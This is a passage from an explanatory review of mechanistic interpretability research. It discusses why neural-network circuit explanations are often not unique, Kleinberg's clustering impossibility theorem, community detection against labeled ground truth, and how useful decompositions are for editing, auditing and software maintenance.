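- Circuit first: find every circuit that gives the right answers on its own, then list the ways to read its neurons as logic gates.
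- Algorithm first: choose an algorithm for XOR, then look for groups of neurons that match its steps. To test a match, swap a group's activity between inputs and check that the output changes as the algorithm predicts.

The circuit-first search found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 536 interpretations each, for a total of 45,543 explanations. The algorithm-first search tried only two of the 56 available algorithms, and both matched the network, with 159 perfect matches in total.

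One neuron can be interpreted in several ways. Suppose a neuron's activation is the sum of two inputs, each 0 or 1, so it is 0, 1 or 2. The neuron computes OR if any value above 0.5 counts as "on", and AND if only values above 1.5 count. If each of six neurons had three possible interpretations, there would be 3⁶, or 729, combinations.

Méloux and colleagues then varied the size of the network. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first search. No network had exactly one circuit-first explanation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one algorithm-first match.

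These counts probably exaggerate the number of different mechanisms. If five edges make no difference to a circuit, keeping or dropping each of them gives 2⁵ = 32 perfect circuits. The study also counts the same algorithm in two places as two incompatible explanations. A circuit that works alone may not be what the intact network uses, as with the three-edge circuit that Chen and colleagues found in GPT-2 small. The algorithm-first tests do intervene on the intact network, but they didn't give a unique answer either.

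XOR is also a simple test because it has only four combinations of inputs. When the researchers trained networks of one size to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell as gates were added, up to about four. Networks that compute more seem to have fewer possible explanations, while larger networks have more. Language models are larger and also compute more, so the toy results don't show whether they would have more explanations or fewer.

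The same problem appeared in a somewhat larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 perfect circuits, each of which would reproduce the whole network's answers when combined with all the earlier layers.

### Interchangeable neurons in language models

Bayat Makou and colleagues take their interchangeable circuits as evidence that non-uniqueness persists in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) looked for non-uniqueness in groups small enough to test exhaustively.

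Yavuz started from a demonstration by the company Goodfire, in which removing 18 neurons from a language model changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". Yavuz used three smaller models and similar two-step questions, such as naming the capital of the country that has the Eiffel Tower. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and overwrote their activations with those from a run on the first step alone, whose answer is "France" in this example. In 28 of 32 combinations of model and question, the model then ranked the intermediate answer above the final one. Overwriting 12 random neurons never had this effect.

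Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz tested them all. The smallest subset that changed the answer had between one and eight neurons. In 17 of the 28 successful cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it. This happened in 13 of 15 cases when the model was less confident in its original answer, but in 4 of 13 when it was more confident. Yavuz chose the confidence threshold after seeing some of the results, so this comparison is exploratory.

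The neurons' effects mostly added up, which may explain the pattern. Suppose four neurons each reduce the model's preference for the right answer by 2 logits. If the preference starts at 3, any two neurons can reverse it, so two separate pairs both work. If it starts at 5, reversing it takes three neurons, and any two sets of three must overlap. If addition does explain the pattern, the separate pairs are parts of one combined effect rather than rival mechanisms.

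### Kleinberg's impossibility theorem

Partitions face a more general difficulty. Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, considers algorithms that take the distances between points and return a partition. It seems reasonable to want three properties from such an algorithm:

- Scale invariance: multiplying every distance by the same positive number does not change the partition.
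- Richness: the algorithm can return any partition, given suitable distances.
- Consistency: if points in the same group move closer together and points in different groups move further apart, the partition stays the same.

Kleinberg proved that no clustering algorithm has all three properties. Four points are enough to show the idea. Suppose an algorithm is rich and consistent. Since it is rich, some set of distances makes it put all four points in one group. By consistency, it will do the same whenever every distance is small enough, say at most 1. Another set of distances makes it return the pairs {1, 2} and {3, 4}. It will return them again whenever the distances within pairs are small enough, say at most 1, and the distances between pairs are large enough, say at least 10.

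If the distances are 0.01 within each pair and 1 between pairs, none exceeds 1, so the algorithm returns one group. Multiplying every distance by 10 gives 0.1 and 10, and the algorithm then returns the two pairs, so it is not scale-invariant. The same argument works for any partition and a finer version of it.

An algorithm can have any two of the properties. For example, single linkage lacks richness if it always returns a fixed number of groups, and it lacks scale invariance if it merges points only up to a fixed distance. Filan and colleagues fixed the number of groups at twelve when they clustered neurons. Anyone who clusters a network has to make some such choice, and it partly shapes the result.

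The theorem concerns how one algorithm behaves across all possible distances, so it does not imply that a particular network lacks a best partition. A given network might have groups so distinct that every sensible algorithm finds them. The theorem also doesn't cover circuits, which can overlap, or subspaces.

Consistency is also open to question. Suppose an algorithm puts four points in one group, and then points 1 and 2 move very close together, as do points 3 and 4. Consistency requires the algorithm to keep returning one group, though many people would now see two. Kleinberg shows that versions of familiar algorithms satisfy weaker sets of requirements, so a researcher can reject full consistency without giving up on clustering.

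### Why labels are not ground truth

Researchers who look for communities in social networks have often used recorded facts about people as an answer key. Peel, Larremore and Clauset (2016) argue against this practice in *The ground truth about metadata and community detection in networks*. One of their examples is a karate club with 34 members that split into two factions after a dispute. Researchers commonly grade algorithms on whether they recover the factions from the members' social ties.

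But the factions are not the only sensible way to divide the club's members. A standard statistical model, which groups people with similar patterns of ties, tends to separate leaders from followers. A version that allows for how many ties each person has gives groups closer to the factions, so it scores better on the usual test. If the records had listed the club's officers instead of the factions, the first model might have scored better with the same ties.

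When the groups an algorithm finds in a network don't match the nodes' labels, Peel and colleagues give four possible reasons. The labels may be irrelevant to the links between nodes, the labels and groups may reflect different aspects of the network, there may be no groups to find, or the algorithm may have done badly, which is what researchers usually assume. The same ambiguity arises when a circuit-finding method disagrees with a published circuit, or when an architecture recovery tool disagrees with one of several architects.

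Peel and colleagues also prove two relevant theorems. One is that the links in a network do not determine the true groups, because different processes with different groups can produce the same links. The eight-unit ring is an example, since a programmer could have built it with either partition in mind.

A "no free lunch" theorem shows that all community-detection algorithms are equally accurate when averaged over every possible problem, if accuracy is the information an algorithm's grouping shares with the true groups, corrected for chance. Roughly, if every partition of a network is equally likely to be the true one, no guess is better than any other.

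That average includes problems in which the true groups are unrelated to the links. Trained networks are a small subset of all networks, and one method may well be best for them. The theorem on uniqueness assumes that the links are the only evidence, but interpretability researchers can also run the network and intervene on it.

But more evidence helps only if there is a fact to discover. In the eight-unit ring, we know what every unit does and what happens when we ablate it, and both partitions are still reasonable. Peel and colleagues assume that true groups helped produce the links and are now hidden. Training does not start with groups of neurons, so a trained network may have no such hidden groups.

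### Would stricter criteria leave one answer?

Méloux and colleagues doubt that preferring the simplest explanation is enough, because it seems wrong to reject a completely different explanation merely for having one more node. Simplicity also did not single out one explanation in their experiments.

Simplicity also depends on the choice of parts. A task that uses x + y needs two units on the original axes, but only one direction if the axes are rotated so that one lines up with x + y. Using learned features still leaves a choice, because they are not a unique decomposition of a model's activity, as *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) points out. For example, sparse autoencoders can split one feature into several, depending on the experimenter's settings.

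Méloux and colleagues see more promise in requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's states and to justify anything it leaves out. This would have helped with the made-up network in which either P or Q could produce the first point. The circuit of P, S and T and the circuit of Q, S and T would both fail, because neither accounts for the backup it leaves out. The circuit of all four components would pass, leaving one answer instead of two. The requirement would not help us choose between the partitions of the eight-unit ring, because both include every unit.

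### Treating equivalent answers as one

Perhaps many of the answers are different descriptions of one mechanism. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose that two explanations are equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other. Nobody can check every network, so they approximate this with a test that compares two models:

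1. Make variants of each model by changing components outside its circuit, which should leave the mechanism alone.
2. Check whether each model's internal activity is more like that of its own variant or that of the other model.
3. Repeat this many times, and let p be the proportion of comparisons in which the model's own variant is closer.

congruity = 1 − |2p − 1|

If the models share a mechanism, each should be as close to the other model as to its own variant. Then p is 0.5 and congruity is 1. If a model is always closer to its own variant, congruity is 0.

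Sun and Toneva first tried this on networks trained to follow known algorithms for deciding whether a list of ten numbers contained each number from 1 to 10. They wrote six algorithms, four that sorted the list and two that counted to detect duplicates, and trained 100 transformers to follow each one. Networks with the same algorithm had high congruity. Average congruity was 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting.

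On indirect object identification, congruity averaged 0.13 between GPT-2 and Pythia models, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. This is the expected pattern, because earlier researchers had found different circuits in the two families. But Sun and Toneva had to use those researchers' circuits to decide which components they could safely change when making the variants. If a circuit omitted something important, the variants might not share the original's mechanism.

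With a score such as 0.43, the researcher also has to choose whether to treat the four sorting algorithms as one. This works for someone who only wants to know whether a network sorts its input, but someone who wants to edit a particular step needs to distinguish them.

### Choosing by purpose

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) reject the assumption that there is "One True Decomposition". Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without treating any of these as the only correct level. Williams and colleagues therefore want researchers to judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention for a given purpose. On this view, researchers don't have to choose between the input and output partitions of the eight-unit ring, because each can suit a different purpose.

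Differences in purpose or in the kind of simplification do not explain the XOR results, because Méloux and colleagues held both fixed and still found thousands of explanations. They suggest that uniqueness might not matter if an explanation is good enough for prediction and control. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics are a precedent, since they posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions.

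The physics comparison works only when the explanations agree about every intervention that matters, in which case a researcher can use either. If two explanations of a network predict different results for some intervention, researchers can try it and see which is wrong.

### What if no decomposition is good enough?

All these replies assume that at least one good decomposition exists. Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, propose a way to test that assumption for classifiers. They make one part for each class, using a mask that switches off some of the original network's units, and combine the parts by choosing the class whose part gives the highest score. The decomposition must then satisfy a "contract" with three conditions:

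- Agreement: near the network's decision boundary, the combined parts give a different answer from the original on at most 10% of inputs.
- Limited overlap: no two parts have a Jaccard overlap above 0.5.
- Smaller parts: each part leaves out at least 30% of the network.

The decision boundary is where a tiny change to the input can change the predicted class. Lee and colleagues focus on it because two networks can have similar overall accuracy but make different predictions near it. They find inputs near the boundary by taking the 20% with the smallest logit margin, which is the gap between the highest and second-highest logits.

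They compared their method of learning masks with methods designed to shrink networks. The table shows results for the language model BERT-small on two text-classification tasks.

| Task and method | Disagreement near the boundary | Largest overlap | Meets the contract? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 classes, learned masks | 0.05 | 0.36 | yes |
| 14 classes, Wanda removing single weights | 0.01 | 0.99 | no |
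| 14 classes, Wanda removing whole units | 0.38 | 0.99 | no |
| 14 classes, pruning by mutual information | 0.35 | 0.87 | no |
| 4 classes of news, learned masks | 0.21 | 0.40 | no |

Agreement with the original network's answers is not enough, as the second row shows. Wanda, a pruning method, reproduced those answers almost perfectly, but its 14 parts were nearly identical subnetworks.

Two image classifiers, ResNet-34 and DeiT-small, also failed. They could keep their answers near the boundary only if their parts overlapped heavily. Lee and colleagues conclude that language transformers are much easier to decompose than vision models. That is a strong conclusion to draw from one success and one failure in language, both with the same small model, and one image task.

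The overlap limit is also loose. The learned masks kept half the units in each part, and two random halves of a network have an expected overlap of about 1/3. The largest overlap in the successful decomposition was 0.36, so meeting the limit ruled out near-copies but did not show that the parts were more separate than random ones.

The contract also doesn't require every part to do its own job well. In the successful case, the worst part disagreed with the original on 51% of the inputs near the boundary, but the other parts compensated. This disagreement would be a problem for an engineer who wanted to reuse that part alone.

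A small logit margin does not always mean that an input is near the boundary. If the margin is 1, the boundary is 0.1 away when the margin shrinks by 10 per unit of distance, but 10 away when it shrinks by 0.1. Lee and colleagues give a proof that their test estimates disagreement near the true boundary, but they treat a small margin and a short distance as the same thing.

A failure under the contract shows only that this search found no acceptable division by class. Hod and colleagues' results suggest that image classifiers may divide better by visual features, such as edges and textures, which many classes share. A success doesn't show that the division is unique, because a different set of masks might also meet the contract.

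### What are recovered architectures worth to maintainers?

Researchers who judge decompositions by purpose need evidence that the decompositions are useful. For software engineers, maintenance is an obvious purpose. Link and colleagues assessed three recovery methods by what they thought a maintainer would need. For example, a method should always give the same result for the same program, change its result only slightly when the program changes slightly, and show why it grouped the files as it did.

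They applied the methods to versions of Android, Hadoop and a related program called Chukwa. The simplest method, PKG, groups files by their Java packages. It met every criterion except showing the reasons behind the structure. ACDC, the software clustering tool, did not show which pattern had put a file in its group, and it crashed on the current version of Android.

ARC, which groups files by the themes in their words, ran out of memory on Android. Of its 100 themes for Hadoop, 67 contained the word "hadoop", and some of its themes for Chukwa came from the wording of the software licence. When the researchers changed one letter in a comment, the old and new results had a MoJoFM similarity of only 61%. But repeated runs on an unchanged version of Chukwa had an average similarity below 72%, so much of that difference may have been noise.

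PKG did well by repeating what the developers had already written down. It would be useful for tracking changes between versions, but not for learning why the program is structured as it is. Link and colleagues made these judgements themselves, without giving maintainers any tasks. Their study can show which tools would be frustrating to use, but not whether a recovered architecture saves anyone time.

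### Do decompositions of neural networks help with real tasks?

Editing is a natural use for a decomposition, because someone who knows which part does a job can change that part alone. Yavuz's 12 neurons allowed a fairly precise edit, replacing a final answer with the intermediate one. The effect carried over to rephrasings of the same question but was much weaker on other questions. Some of the effect was also just disruption, since inserting activations from an unrelated two-step question typically removed 85–92% of the model's preference for the right answer.

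*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) suggests a general obstacle to editing. Circuits made of whole components were consistent across inputs but not specific to one task, while circuits made of individual neurons were specific but not consistent. An editor needs both properties, because changing a circuit that serves several tasks may harm performance on the others, and changing one that varies between inputs may miss some of the cases that need fixing.

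Small parts could also make a network easier to verify, that is, to prove that it behaves correctly for a whole range of inputs. Lee and colleagues present this as a benefit of their method, but they report no verification experiment and leave the connection to future work. A proof about the parts would also not automatically hold for the original network, because the contract lets the parts disagree with it on up to 10% of inputs near the boundary, where wrong answers are most likely.

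The most direct evidence on auditing is Mahale's test of statements for the EU's AI Act. Even when the statements named only the layers and the circuits were the same size, 27% of pairs differed, so two auditors would still disagree that often. For random circuits, 38% of pairs differed.

Random circuits and random neurons are easy baselines to beat, so a decomposition should also be compared with simpler methods that serve the same purpose. An auditor could test the system's behaviour directly, and an editor could change the prompt or retrain the model on a few corrected examples. A decomposition is worth the effort only if it does better than these methods or does something they cannot.

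Prediction might offer such a case. Sun and Toneva suggest that if a small model and a large one share a mechanism, researchers could study the small one and apply the explanation to the large one. In their test, Pythia models of very different sizes had high congruity. Researchers could test this further by using the small model's circuit to predict the effects of new ablations in the large model, then comparing those predictions with a simple guess, such as the average effect of ablating a component in the same layer.

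### Are useful modules real or only convenient?

A module can be useful for prediction even if its description is wrong. In another experiment, Yavuz selected 12 neurons in a small Qwen model that answered multiple-choice questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. On ten new questions, zeroing the same 12 neurons reduced the preference by 24%. Describing them as the neurons that store capitals could still be wrong.

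But when Yavuz replaced their activations with values from other capital questions, the model's preference hardly changed. The neurons had almost the same activations for every question, so they could not have carried information about which city was right. They supplied a steady signal that the model needed. It was therefore correct and useful to predict that zeroing these neurons would hurt performance, even though describing them as storing capitals was wrong.

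A module's usefulness is therefore better evidence when it extends to interventions unlike the one used to select the module. Yavuz selected the capital group by its response to zeroing, and the group's description failed when the intervention changed. If a module's description keeps predicting the results of new kinds of intervention, the module probably reflects something about how the network works.

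It still need not be the only such module. Both partitions of the eight-unit ring correctly predict real causes and effects in the network, so we can choose whichever is more convenient without affecting whether the predictions are true.
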